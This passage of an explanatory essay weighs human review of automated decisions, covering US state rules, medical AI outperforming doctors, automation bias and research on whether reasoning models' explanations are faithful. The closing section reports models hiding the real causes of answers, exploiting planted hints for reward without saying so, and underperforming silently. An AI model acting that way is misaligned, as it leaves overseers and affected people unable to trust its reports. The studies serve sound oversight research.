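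California's privacy regulations on automated decisions also apply from 1 January 2027. They cover only tools that substantially replace human decision-making, according to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026). A tool is not covered if a person knows how to interpret its output, analyses it along with other relevant information, and has the authority to change the decision. Colorado has no such general exclusion, according to the law firm ZwillGen, although a company whose staff independently reviewed every output might argue that the software had no material influence.

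Businesses covered by the California rules must generally let people opt out of the automated decision or appeal to a human afterwards, so an applicant can choose a human decision even if the human is less accurate. The rules exempt tools that assess only whether someone can do a job or a course, provided that the tools work for that purpose and do not unlawfully discriminate. In those cases, evidence about the tool replaces the individual's right to a human decision.

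### Green's case against human oversight

That substitution resembles a broader proposal from Ben Green, a researcher at the University of Michigan. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2022) examined 41 policy documents from around the world. Twenty restricted decisions made solely by machine, as the GDPR does. Fourteen stressed that officials kept their discretion, and seven required human involvement to be "meaningful" without precisely defining the word. Those seven broadly agreed that reviewers should be able to override the algorithm, understand it and avoid relying on it too much, which is close to what Colorado later enacted.

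Green first objects that people cannot do what these policies expect of them. Officials who are free to override an algorithm often do so badly. Judges in several US jurisdictions overrode recommendations to release defendants before trial, which raised detention rates, and they were often harsher on Black defendants than on white defendants with the same risk score. Police in London instead trusted the algorithm too much, judging facial recognition matches to be correct at three times the actual rate. Explanations sometimes made people trust wrong recommendations more, and training reduced automation bias without eliminating it.

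Green cites some contrary evidence from a study of a child welfare tool in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, in which staff overrode many of the algorithm's errors. He also thinks better design might help, for example by having people make a preliminary decision before they see the algorithm's. That would give Colorado evidence of independent judgement, but someone would still have to decide which to follow when the person and the algorithm disagreed.

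Green doubts that design can solve the underlying problem. Agencies adopt an algorithm because it predicts better than their staff, then ask the same staff to check its predictions. He argues that judging a prediction is harder than making one. This objection gets stronger as systems improve, but it mainly applies to people second-guessing a prediction. It is weaker when a tenant produces a document that the software never saw.

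Green's second objection is that a promise of human oversight makes bad algorithms look acceptable and moves the blame to junior staff. Detroit police arrested a Black man after a false facial recognition match. The technology companies and the police chief blamed the officers' investigation, though the chief himself had said the system was wrong 96 per cent of the time. Green holds the chief and the companies more responsible, because they chose to use the system.

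Green makes a similar criticism of a Wisconsin Supreme Court ruling that allowed judges to consider a risk score when sentencing. The court upheld one man's sentence, reasoning that the judge would have imposed it without the score. Green replies that a score is useful only if it can change a sentence, so it needs to be good enough to do so. A highly accurate system makes fewer errors that human oversight could be used to excuse, but the reviewer may be in an even worse position, because her employer can blame her both for accepting the rare wrong output and for overriding a right one.

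Green would replace reliance on human oversight with institutional oversight, in two stages. First, an agency that wants to use an algorithm must justify it in writing. Some uses would be banned, and he thinks police facial recognition should be one of them. For the rest, the agency must consider how much discretion the decision requires and whether the algorithm has passed rigorous, transparent tests. If a decision needs little discretion and the algorithm is trustworthy, Green would let it decide mostly or entirely alone, and he warns that too much human involvement could make decisions worse. If the decision needs a lot of discretion and the algorithm is untrustworthy, people should decide without it. In mixed cases, people would remain in charge, and the agency could use the algorithm only as far as research showed it helped them.

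The agency would also have to show that its staff can provide any oversight it promises. Green suggests testing this on laypeople first, because that is quick and cheap, and then on practitioners. After adopting the algorithm, the agency would keep monitoring how staff used it, for example by checking their overrides for racial disparities.

In the second stage, the public or an elected body must approve the plan before the agency can use the algorithm. Green's model for cities is Cambridge, Massachusetts, where departments have needed the city council's approval for surveillance technology since 2018. State and federal agencies could publish their plans for comment, as they do with new regulations.

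Colorado instead dropped impact assessments and kept individual review. Green writes about government, and his public approval stage would be hard to apply to every landlord, but a landlord could test whether its reviewers improve decisions. His proposal also has a gap, because even if a good system is approved in advance, a tenant whose file is wrong still needs someone who can change the decision. His test for discretion is also dated because it assumes that algorithms follow predetermined rules, while a current language model can respond to an unusual letter from a tenant. But a decision may also involve a choice between competing goals, such as protecting a landlord's income and keeping a family housed, and greater accuracy does not settle who should make that choice.

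### Purposes other than accuracy

Green judges human oversight largely by whether it improves decisions. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), US law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price agree that adding a person can make a system worse, and that lawmakers often do it without thinking it through. But they also identify roles other than correcting errors, such as keeping a service running when the machine fails, helping to justify a decision, treating the people affected with dignity, taking responsibility, and slowing down a process that would otherwise move too fast. They want lawmakers to specify which role they intend, because each requires different powers and working conditions.

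A reviewer can do some of these jobs without being more accurate than the software. An employee at the property company can delay an eviction, listen to the tenant and give reasons in her own name. The August draft would support the delay, since it requires the company to suspend an adverse outcome during the review where possible. Holding the reviewer responsible for the decision is harder to defend. If she cannot tell when the software is wrong, making her answer for its mistakes is the blame-shifting that Green describes, and the manager who chose the software should answer for them instead.

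Colorado's act doesn't specify its reviewer's purpose, but most of its conditions concern correcting errors. A reviewer whose main purpose was to treat people with respect would need other things, above all time and contact with the tenant. The August draft guarantees that the tenant can explain her objection in writing and get a written answer within 45 days, but it doesn't require anyone to speak to her.

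## Medical diagnosis: doctors checking a system that outperforms them

The Colorado tenant example assumed software that predicts better than the staff who review it. In medicine, researchers have measured such a gap between AI and doctors, as well as what happens when doctors can change the AI's answer. A doctor who checks an AI's diagnosis before acting on it is carrying out human review, and a second opinion from another doctor is the closest thing most patients have to an appeal.

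### How far MAI-DxO outscores physicians

In October 2026, *Science* published Microsoft's study of MAI-DxO, a system that diagnoses patients step by step. Medical AI has usually taken in all of a patient's symptoms and results at once, according to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026). MAI-DxO instead chooses questions, orders tests based on the answers, and revises its possible diagnoses as it goes.

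An earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (Nori, Daswani and colleagues, 2025), describes the test. It uses 304 difficult cases that the *New England Journal of Medicine* published between 2017 and 2025. A doctor or an AI starts with two or three sentences about the patient and can then ask questions, order tests or commit to a diagnosis. A language model called the gatekeeper has the full case file and reveals a finding only when asked for it specifically. If the published case doesn't include a test, the gatekeeper makes up a plausible result, because answering "not available" had hinted that the test was the wrong one to order. Another model compares the final diagnosis with the published one and counts it as correct if it would lead to much the same treatment.

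MAI-DxO is a single language model playing five roles. One role keeps a ranked list of the three likeliest diseases, one chooses tests, one argues against the leading diagnosis, one watches costs and one checks the others for consistency. A Chinese account of the study, 字母榜's *顶刊给“AI医生”正名* (2026), describes a patient who had been falling for months and had weak legs, bruises, bleeding gums and lost teeth. OpenAI's GPT-5, without the five roles, investigated nerve disorders and ended with a vague explanation involving several causes. MAI-DxO linked the gum and tooth problems to an earlier gastric bypass and a diet with little fruit. It proposed scurvy and ordered a vitamin C test, which confirmed the diagnosis.

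MAI-DxO got about 83 per cent of the 304 cases right. Generalist physicians got 22 per cent without reference materials and 36 per cent with textbooks and internet searches, according to the Korean report *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개* (박, 2026). On a second set of cases, from US emergency admissions, the system scored 80 per cent and physicians 47 per cent. Much of this ability comes from the underlying model. In the 2025 version, OpenAI's o3 scored 78.6 per cent without the five roles, while its older GPT-4o scored 49.3 per cent, so the system's lead over physicians is likely to widen as the models improve.

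The comparison is somewhat unfair to doctors. The physicians were generalists working alone, and 박 relays an objection from the news site TechCrunch that hospitals give cases this hard to specialists or teams. Every journal case also had a known diagnosis, so the 83 per cent doesn't measure how often the system would find a disease in someone who has nothing much wrong. Some of the older cases may have been in the models' training data, which is partly why Nori and colleagues held back the newest 56 as a separate test. The gatekeeper also supplied each patient's details as tidy text, so nobody had to notice a limp or get an honest answer about drinking. Microsoft has now begun a study with real patients at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston.

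The gap is smaller in records of real patients. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes another study in *Science*, in which researchers at Harvard and Beth Israel gave an OpenAI model the records of emergency patients. At triage, the model's diagnosis was exact or nearly so in 67 per cent of 76 cases, against 55 per cent for doctors. The model was older than the ones Microsoft used and received only text. The competence gap between AI and doctors therefore seems real, but its size depends heavily on which cases and doctors the researchers choose.

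### When an override helps

The formula for the value of a second look, introduced with Eldridge's disability benefits, also shows how good a reviewer has to be. Take a yes-or-no decision, such as whether a scan shows a tumour. The system is right in a share *a* of cases. The reviewer overrides a share *d* of its errors and a share *f* of its correct outputs. On a yes-or-no question, overriding a wrong answer always produces the right one, so accuracy after review is

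$$a+d(1-a)-f\,a$$

This is higher than *a* only if the reviewer fixes more answers than she spoils, which means

$$\frac{d}{f}>\frac{a}{1-a}$$

Suppose a radiologist overrides half of the system's errors (*d* = 0.5) and a tenth of its correct outputs (*f* = 0.1). She is five times as likely to override a wrong answer as a right one, which is respectable. But whether she helps depends on the system she is checking:

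| Accuracy of the system alone | Accuracy after her review | Ratio *d/f* needed to break even |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 78% | 2.3 |
| 83.3% | 83.3% | 5 |
| 90% | 86% | 9 |
| 95% | 88% | 19 |
| 99% | 89.6% | 99 |

Suppose a doctor corrects half of a system's errors but also overturns a tenth of its correct answers. Her review improves accuracy if the system is right 70 per cent of the time, makes no difference at about 83 per cent, and reduces accuracy at 95 per cent. Out of 1,000 scans, the 95 per cent system gets 50 wrong, and she corrects 25 of them. It gets 950 right, and she overturns 95 of them. Only 25 of her 120 overrides are right, though each probably seemed right to her. On a yes-or-no question, review improves accuracy exactly when more than half of the overrides are right.

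A reviewer who is less accurate than the system can still help, but only by being selective about when she disagrees.

In practice the threshold is usually higher than the formula suggests. Most diagnoses aren't yes-or-no, so a doctor who rightly rejects one disease may replace it with another wrong one. The share *d* may also shrink as systems improve, if the remaining errors are ones that doctors miss too. But the formula counts every error equally, and a missed tumour is usually worse than an unnecessary follow-up scan. A doctor who catches a few more tumours but orders many extra scans could lower accuracy and still help her patients.

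### What happens when people have the last word

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) provides the broadest evidence. It pooled 106 experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that measured the performance of people alone, AI alone and the two together. In more than 95 per cent of the set-ups, people saw the AI's output and made the final decision. The paper expressed each difference in standard deviations (Hedges' *g*) to compare hospital studies with studies of hotel reviews.

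On average, people with AI did better than people alone (*g* = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (*g* = −0.23). The combination beat both when people outperformed the AI (*g* = 0.46), but did worse than the AI alone when the AI outperformed people (*g* = −0.54).

One experiment in the set shows both patterns, with the same design and an AI of the same accuracy. When the task was to spot fake hotel reviews, the AI alone was right 73 per cent of the time, people alone 55 per cent, and the two together 69 per cent. When the task was to classify pictures of birds, the AI again scored 73 per cent, but people scored 81 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at telling when to trust the AI. In terms of the override condition, the people classifying birds had a high *d* and a low *f*,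 while those judging hotel reviews overturned more right answers than wrong ones.

Showing people the AI's confidence or an explanation made no significant difference on average. This is discouraging for laws like Colorado's, which rely on giving the reviewer the principal factors behind an output.

The meta-analysis is best treated as an earlier baseline. Its AI systems are old, many participants were students or online workers, and the results varied greatly between experiments. Only three experiments divided the task in advance between the people and the AI. The average therefore mostly describes a person who looks at the same case as the AI and then decides.

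Loconte, Monaro and colleagues (2025), in *Humans incorrectly reject confident accusatory AI judgments*, studied that arrangement with a much better model and a task people do very poorly, detecting lies. Meta-analyses find that laypeople do no better than chance and that police experience doesn't help much. The researchers showed 373 people written statements about events such as surgery or a car accident, half of them deceptive, together with the verdict of a fictitious AI lie detector. The detector was right 89 per cent of the time for some participants and 54 per cent for others. Letting people make the final judgement either worsened the detector's performance or made no difference. The researchers also cite an earlier experiment in which accuracy fell from the lie detector's 69 per cent to about chance when people could overrule or adjust its verdicts.

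Participants followed the accurate detector more than the poor one. But they departed from its verdicts more often when it was more confident, especially when it said that someone was lying. They overestimated their own ability to detect lies, and Loconte and colleagues think they were also reluctant to call a stranger a liar. That reluctance can do some good, since it would have reinstated some honest drivers in the hypothetical fraud detector case, along with many cheats. But as with the tenant software, a more lenient threshold would also reinstate honest drivers, with fewer errors.

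Doctors did better in a trial that gave them a more careful way of working with AI. In Everett, Bunning and colleagues' *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* (2026), 70 US physicians worked through up to six written cases in an hour. They used a version of GPT-4 instructed to analyse each case independently, compare its analysis with the doctor's and criticise both. Some doctors saw the AI's analysis before giving their own, while others answered first and revised after seeing it. Two physicians who didn't know which group an answer came from graded the diagnoses, the supporting evidence and the next steps.

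Doctors scored 75 per cent without AI, 85 per cent when the AI went first and 82 per cent when it went second. The AI alone averaged 87 per cent, but the difference between that and the doctors' scores with AI was not statistically significant. The AI helped the doctors considerably, but there is no sign that they improved on its results and no clear evidence that they made them worse. However, the trial was too small to rule out a loss of a few points, and all the cases were on paper.

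How doctors work with the AI seems to matter. An earlier study used the same cases with an ordinary chatbot, and doctors who had it did barely better than those who did not. According to epocrates' *Will AI alone best physician-AI collaboration?* (2026), doctors using GPT-4 in that study scored 76 per cent and GPT-4 alone scored 92 per cent. The later design closed most of that gap, largely by bringing the doctors' answers closer to the AI's. That makes it a good way to help doctors but less clearly a good way to check the AI, because a doctor who moves towards its right answers may also move towards its wrong ones.

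### Accepting wrong advice

In the trial by Everett and colleagues, some doctors answered before they saw the AI's analysis. After they saw it, their scores on the final diagnosis and next steps rose in 52 cases and fell in 12. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (2025) reports a trial in Pakistan that planted errors in the AI's output to test directly for automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine. Automation bias had been a worry about untrained users, so the researchers recruited 44 physicians who had each completed 20 hours of training in how language models work and how to evaluate their output critically.

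Each physician had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. For half of the physicians, the researchers had deliberately put errors into three of the six recommendations. Those physicians scored 73.3 per cent on average, against 84.9 per cent for the group with unaltered advice. After statistical adjustment, the difference was 14 points. If the entire difference came from the three altered cases, scores on those cases were about 28 points lower.

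The trial had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether the physicians did worse with bad advice than they would have with none. An AI that is wrong half the time is also much worse than any a hospital would knowingly install. But a reviewer is supposed to be most useful when the AI is often wrong, and these physicians, who had recent training and were free to ignore the AI, still let many of its errors through.

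In the override condition, automation bias (trusting the AI too much) lowers *d*, so doctors miss more of the AI's errors, while overconfidence in their own judgment raises *f*, so they override more of its correct answers. A hospital can't fix both problems by telling doctors to rely on the AI more, or to rely on it less, because either instruction makes one of them worse. Doctors need to get better at telling the AI's errors from its correct answers, which 20 hours of training did not achieve here.

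Better systems may also make people check less. Gérard Cachon, who studies business operations, argues in Wharton Human AI Research's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* that motivating people to inspect carefully becomes more expensive as errors get rarer. If a system is right 98 per cent of the time, a doctor reads 50 files on average to find one error, and she gets no visible reward for checking the other 49. Hospitals could insert known errors to keep reviewers alert and to measure *d*, as the researchers in Pakistan did, but they would have to remove each one before it reached a patient.

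### Losing the skill to check

A reviewer's ability may also decline while she relies on the system. The best-known evidence comes from Poland, where Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied four centres that had introduced AI to help find polyps during colonoscopies. They compared colonoscopies done without the AI in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after. The share in which doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can become cancerous, fell from 28.4 per cent to 22.4 per cent. The doctors were experienced, and each had performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

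The study was observational, so it can't establish that the AI caused the fall. The patients before and after were different people, and the centres may have changed in other ways, such as how busy they were. Three months is also a short time to lose a skill built over thousands of procedures. Perhaps the doctors had got used to a machine pointing at the polyps and searched less actively without it, which would be easier to reverse than a loss of skill. The study measured how well doctors find polyps unaided, which isn't quite the same as how well they notice an AI's mistakes.

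If the effect is real, though, it undermines human review in a way that no single case would reveal. The override condition gets harder to meet because *a* rises, and the reviewer's *d* falls at the same time. The World Economic Forum opinion article *The oversight paradox* proposes that professionals regularly practise without AI, as pilots fly without autopilot. But if the AI does find more polyps, patients whose doctors practise without it get a worse examination. Practising on simulators and old cases with known answers would avoid this.

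### Whether to take the doctor out

*Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best in Medical Care?*, an essay published in the medical journal *JAMA* in August 2026, argues that AI alone may soon be better than doctors who use AI, at least for some tasks. The lead author, Ezekiel Emanuel, is a bioethicist. According to Medical Economics' *When will human physicians start dragging down AI in health care?* (2026), his three co-authors include Neal Khosla, who runs the AI clinic company Curai Health, and Vinod Khosla, who has invested in both Curai and OpenAI.

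They list five tasks: taking a history, diagnosing, choosing tests, recommending treatment and managing chronic disease. They think AI could be ready to do some of these tasks alone by 2030. They rely on the meta-analysis of 106 experiments, and on a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than the AI alone. They also cite research on algorithm aversion, the tendency to reject a machine's advice even after hearing that it is more accurate. It appears in about 75 per cent of studies on the subject and is strongest among highly trained experts. If that holds for medicine, sending a case to a more senior doctor could make *f* worse.

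In a randomised trial, people with type 2 diabetes who used a voice-based AI to adjust their insulin reached the right dose in a median of 15 days, compared with more than 56 days for those who received ordinary care from physicians. Insulin dosing is a promising area for AI to work without a doctor approving each step, because blood sugar readings soon show whether the dose is working, even to someone who could not have calculated it.

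The authors acknowledge that most of their other evidence comes from simulated cases. Epocrates points out that they dismiss a less favourable meta-analysis of 83 studies because most of those studies used outdated models, although newer models have since replaced those in their own examples too. The authors treat radiology as an exception, where doctors and AI work best together because AI alone has not reliably beaten doctors.

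The medical evidence is too weak to support their boldest claim, that doctors who stay in the loop to correct the AI are likely to make it worse. Everett and colleagues found no significant loss when doctors worked with the AI in a structured way, and Vaccaro and colleagues, who did find losses, concluded that researchers should look for better ways of combining people and AI. It is easier to defend the claim that, on written cases, a doctor's check adds little or no accuracy to a system that outperforms her. That is still a serious problem for anyone who offers patients the doctor's check as their main protection.

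In *Annals of Internal Medicine* in October 2026, Andrew Parsons and Adam Rodman, physicians at the University of Virginia and Harvard, accepted that AI can match or exceed doctors at some diagnostic tasks but argued that doctors should still decide what to do next (UVA Research News, *The Crucial Responsibilities Doctors Must Never Offshore to AI*, 2026). Choosing a treatment means choosing which risks a particular patient should accept, and they argue that this choice has no single correct answer. They also note that clinical trials often leave out people with several illnesses or unusual goals, so departing from the "technically correct answer is often good medicine", and someone must be accountable for that decision.

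The two sides disagree most about treatment. In one comparison behind the *JAMA* essay, Google's medical AI prescribed appropriately in 90 per cent of simulated cases, against 37 per cent for primary care physicians, but a grader can only score a prescription against some standard of what is appropriate. Suppose an 84-year-old with a slow-growing cancer would rather have a good summer than a longer course of chemotherapy. Her doctor couldn't learn that from a guideline, but an AI could ask her, and might well ask more patiently than a hurried doctor would. So the claim that patients' goals matter doesn't by itself show that a human has to weigh them.

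Parsons and Rodman's better argument is about accountability. They think a doctor who will answer for the result, and who expects to see the patient again, weighs the options differently from a system that faces no consequences. They add that the doctor owns the decision only if she still reasons about it. This condition limits what she can fairly answer for. She can explain why she recommended surgery over waiting, given the diagnosis and the patient. But if the diagnosis came from a system whose errors she could not have recognised, Green's objection to blame-shifting applies, and the hospital and the system's developer should answer for it.

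### What a weaker reviewer can add

A doctor who is less accurate than the AI can still improve on it if she knows something it doesn't. The override condition applies separately to each group of patients, and a system that is right 95 per cent of the time overall may be right only 60 per cent of the time about patients who take a medicine that is missing from their records. Among those patients, a doctor who has seen the pill bottle needs a *d/f* of only 1.5 for her overrides to help, compared with 19 for patients overall. She should override the AI for those patients and mostly accept its diagnoses for everyone else. In the scurvy case, the important facts were an old operation and a diet without fruit. If the patient had mentioned the diet only to a nurse, the nurse's note would have been more useful than a specialist's second reading of the file.

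Alex Moehring, an economist, and his colleagues gave hundreds of professional radiologists an AI tool that outperformed about three-quarters of them. On average, radiologists with the tool did no better than those without it. According to Wharton Human AI Research, the radiologists gave the AI too little weight compared with their own judgement. They also treated its reading and their own as separate evidence, even though both came largely from the same image. Moehring suggests that a slightly weaker AI, trained on information the radiologist lacks, could help more than the most accurate one.

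A doctor can also help if she makes different mistakes from the system, provided she doesn't make the final decision. Suppose an AI is right about 95 per cent of scans and a doctor about 80 per cent, and their errors are unrelated. In 1,000 scans they disagree on 230. The AI is right in 190 of those and the doctor in 40, so always following the doctor would lower accuracy. But those 40 cases are most of the AI's 50 errors. If the hospital settles each disagreement with a reliable further test, such as a biopsy, overall accuracy rises to 99 per cent.

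This requires 230 extra tests, some of them unpleasant or risky, to correct 40 errors. It also depends heavily on the doctor and the AI making unrelated errors. If both struggle with the same faint shadows, and the doctor is right in only 10 of the 50 cases the AI gets wrong, even a perfect test for every disagreement raises accuracy only to 96 per cent. A second AI with different weaknesses could also flag cases for testing, perhaps more cheaply.

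To keep their errors unrelated, the hospital has to keep the doctor's and the AI's opinions separate until both are complete. Doctors who see the AI's answer first may anchor on it, and the doctor's answer can also influence the AI. Everett and colleagues had instructed their AI to analyse each case independently, but its list included all three of the doctor's diagnoses in 48 per cent of sampled cases when it received the doctor's answers first, compared with 3 per cent when it went first. If a hospital gives the AI the doctor's notes, the AI's agreement may not be independent confirmation.

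The same reasoning applies to a patient who wants a second opinion on an AI's diagnosis. Another doctor who reads the same file will probably be less accurate than the AI, so if she disagrees with it, the patient has little reason to believe her instead. A doctor who examines the patient, asks about things the records leave out, or orders a test that could prove the diagnosis wrong gives the patient a much better chance of correcting a mistake.

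## Reasoning models that explain themselves: whether the stated reasons are the real ones

A doctor who cannot tell whether an AI's diagnosis is right might still be able to tell whether the reasons for it are good. Colorado's law, which gives reviewers the principal factors behind an output, and the European right to an explanation both rely on this. Checking the reasons only works if they are the ones that produced the answer. In experiments, current AI models often leave out something that changed the result when they explain their answers.

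### From listed weights to written reasons

A traditional credit scorecard adds up points. An applicant might lose 40 points for two late payments and gain 25 for five years in the same job, and the lender refuses anyone who scores below 600. The list of points is the whole calculation, so it is also a complete explanation. Anyone who has the list and the applicant's file can recalculate the score.

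A language model has no such list. It turns the application into numbers and passes them through billions of learned weights, none of which simply stands for late payments. Researchers can probe such a model from outside with methods such as LIME, which makes many small changes to the input, records how the output changes, and fits a simple model to the results. Metikoš and van Domselaar point out that the simple model may hold only for cases close to the one tested, and that several plausible but contradictory explanations can fit the same system.

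A language model can also write an explanation itself. Developers train reasoning models to work through a problem in text, called a chain of thought, before giving a final answer, which contains a shorter explanation. The model generates both in the same way as any other text, and nothing in that process guarantees that they describe what led to the answer, even when they read like a thoughtful person's reasons.

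An explanation can be faithful, understandable and usable for a challenge, and it can have any two of these properties without the third. Moreira, Palatkina and colleagues (2025), in *Explainable AI Systems Must Be Contestable*, separate the last two because understanding a decision does not by itself give anyone a way to change it. Consider a woman whose application for a loan a lender's software refuses:

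- The lender tells her that her credit history was the main factor. This may be true and is easy to understand, but it names no record that she could dispute.
- The software is an enormous scorecard, and the lender sends her the points for all 900 inputs. The list is faithful, and a statistician could use it to show that the lender had counted one debt twice, but she cannot make sense of it herself.
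- The lender tells her that her debts take up 43 per cent of her income, which is too much. She understands this and can dispute the figure or pay off a credit card. If the software actually refused her for another reason, though, she may pay off the card and be refused again.

The unfaithful explanation is the most troublesome of the three because it looks like the best one, but leads her to fix something that made little difference to the decision.

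### A loan decision that changed with one sentence

This happens with real models. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) tested seven language models on hiring, university admissions and 2,500 synthetic loan applications. Another language model suggested features that might affect the decisions, such as the applicant's religion or a formal writing style. For each feature, it wrote two versions of each application that were meant to differ only in that feature. The researchers counted a feature as having an effect if decisions changed more often in one direction than the other. They reported it as a hidden influence if the tested model's reasoning cited it in no more than 30 per cent of the cases in which the decision changed.

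In one pair of applications, a sentence about the applicant's religion changed the decision of Claude Sonnet 4, an Anthropic model from 2025. The finances were identical, but the model treated the applicant's debt as decisive in one version and as outweighed by good credit in the other. It did not give religion as a reason in either. Overall, the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and its reasoning cited religion in only 12.4 per cent of the cases where the decision changed. Two of Google's Gemma models favoured formally written applications by 3.3 and 4.4 points, also mostly without citing the style.

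These effects are small, and the paired applications may have differed in more ways than the researchers intended. A quality check removed 42 per cent of the features they had planned to test. But a shift of 3.7 points is about 37 decisions in every thousand, and an applicant could not detect it from her own refusal, which would give a plausible explanation based on debt. To find it, someone has to run many pairs of applications through the model.

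A model may also mention a sensitive feature without using it. xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned applicants' demographics far more often than the other models, but in loan decisions it often did so to dismiss them as irrelevant.

### Planting a hint and looking for it in the reasoning

The best-known test of faithfulness comes from Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, in *Reasoning models don't always say what they think* (2025). It has four steps:

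1. Ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
2. Ask the same question again with a hint that points to a particular option.
3. Keep the cases in which the model switches to the hinted option. Only the hint has changed, so it very probably caused the switch.
4. Check whether the chain of thought acknowledges the hint.

According to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026), Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hints that had changed its answers 25 per cent of the time, and DeepSeek-R1 did so 39 per cent of the time. There were six kinds of hint, including a claim that a professor favoured the option, the supposed answer placed in the question's metadata, and the supposed answer presented as information from unauthorised access. Chains of thought that left out the hint were longer than those that acknowledged it, so a detailed explanation was no sign of an honest one. When further training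 taught models to exploit hints for reward, they mentioned doing so less than 2 per cent of the time.

Young repeated the test on 12 models with public weights. He used 498 questions and found 10,276 cases in which a hint had changed the answer. On average, the models acknowledged the hint in 70 per cent of these cases, from 40 per cent for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 90 per cent for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not reliably acknowledge hints more often. When the hint was a supposedly leaked answer key, models acknowledged it 79 per cent of the time, but when it was a claim about their own previous answer, they did so only 36 per cent of the time.

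DeepSeek-R1's rate of acknowledging hints rose from 39 per cent in the earlier study to 75 per cent in the later one, but this doesn't show that models became much more faithful within a year. Young attributes the difference to his more explicit hints, a looser standard for what counts as acknowledgement, and possible updates to the model. Classifying the same cases a second way raised his overall average from 70 to 83 per cent. The exact rates therefore mean little, but every model in both studies sometimes failed to mention a hint that had changed its answer.

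The person affected by a decision usually sees even less, because she gets the final answer but not the chain of thought. A companion paper, *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (Young, 2026), used keyword searches and found that in 55 per cent of hint-driven cases the hint appeared in the chain of thought but not in the answer. In another 12 per cent it appeared in neither. OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B followed hints in 819 cases, and the hint appeared in the chain of thought in 93 per cent of them and in the answer in none. Keyword searches can miss paraphrases, but paraphrasing is unlikely to explain such a wide gap. A regulator investigating a refusal would therefore learn much more from the stored chain of thought than from the letter announcing the decision.

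Even the chain of thought may come too late to be the cause of a model's answer. In *Knowledge Knows, Verbalization Tells* (2026), Mirtaheri and Belkin trained simple classifiers on a model's internal numbers. These classifiers could predict whether the model would use a hint before it had written any reasoning, and they were about as accurate as another AI that read the whole chain of thought. A model can also leave out how well it did the work. OpenAI reported in November 2026 that one of its models had done worse work on some tasks without saying so.

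### Evidence that explanations are still informative

Hint tests look for a specific omission, and an explanation can omit something and still tell a reader a good deal. Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, asked whether a model's explanation of one decision helps someone predict its next one. They gave 18 models short descriptions of, for example, a patient who might have heart disease or an employee who might resign. Five other AI models then predicted what each would decide about a similar case, first without its explanation and then with it. The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivered:

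$$\frac{\text{accuracy with explanation}-\text{accuracy without}}{1-\text{accuracy without}}$$

If predictions are right 70 per cent of the time without the explanation and 79 per cent with it, the score is 9/30, or 30 per cent. Scores ranged from 11 to 37 per cent. A model's own explanations improved predictions more than those a different model wrote for the same answer, even when the other model was stronger. This suggests that the explanations contain some information about how the model decides.

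However, between 5 and 15 per cent of explanations were so misleading that all five predictors got the next case wrong. In one example, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 had to choose whether a car should continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. It chose to continue, explaining that it should not take active measures. When the researchers swapped the men and the women, it chose to swerve.

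Mayne and colleagues' results are compatible with the loan experiment. An explanation that correctly lists debt as a factor will help predict many decisions, even if it omits an effect of religion that changes one in thirty. That may be good enough for a bank that wants a rough idea of how its software behaves, but an applicant whose decision changed because of religion has been given the wrong reason.

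### What reasons do to the person who reads them

In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (*npj Digital Medicine*, 2026), Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues had 101 US radiologists each diagnose 20 patients from a short description and one or two scans. One group worked without AI. The others had GPT-4's help in one of three forms: a diagnosis with little or no explanation, a list of five possible diagnoses with brief justifications, or a step-by-step argument for one diagnosis.

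Doctors who saw the AI's step-by-step reasoning were 12.2 percentage points more accurate than those working without AI and 7.2 points more accurate than those who saw only a diagnosis. Neither the diagnosis alone nor the list significantly improved accuracy over working without AI. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that seeing the reasoning helps doctors catch the AI's mistakes.

Their figures for how often radiologists followed GPT-4 give a less encouraging picture:

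| GPT-4's output | Bare diagnosis | List of five | Step by step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right diagnosis, right explanation | 90.1% | 87.7% | 90.8% |
| Right diagnosis, wrong explanation | 81.2% | 75.0% | 94.0% |
| Wrong diagnosis, right explanation | 25.0% | 63.3% | no such cases |
| Wrong diagnosis, wrong explanation | 30.6% | 80.0% | 30.4% |

When GPT-4 was wrong, radiologists who read its step-by-step argument accepted its diagnosis about as often as those who saw only the diagnosis, so the argument did not help them catch more errors. Radiologists who saw a list did much worse, accepting most of the wrong diagnoses. When GPT-4 was right, those who read the argument rejected fewer correct diagnoses than those who saw only the diagnosis. They also accepted a correct diagnosis slightly more often when the argument for it was wrong. If they had been checking the argument, a wrong one should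 have made them less likely to accept the diagnosis.

Part of the advantage came from better advice. GPT-4 was right in 80 per cent of cases when it reasoned step by step and in 75 per cent when it gave only a diagnosis. The step-by-step group still did better after the researchers adjusted statistically for this difference, but not when they kept only the cases in which all the formats were equally right or wrong. GPT-4's step-by-step answers were wrong in only four of the 20 cases, so the figures for its errors are rough. GPT-4 alone outperformed every group of radiologists.

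Another experiment, *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), also found that explanations helped only when the advice was correct. Participants followed 74.6 per cent of correct advice with explanations and 69.9 per cent without them, but overrode around 40 per cent of wrong advice in both cases.

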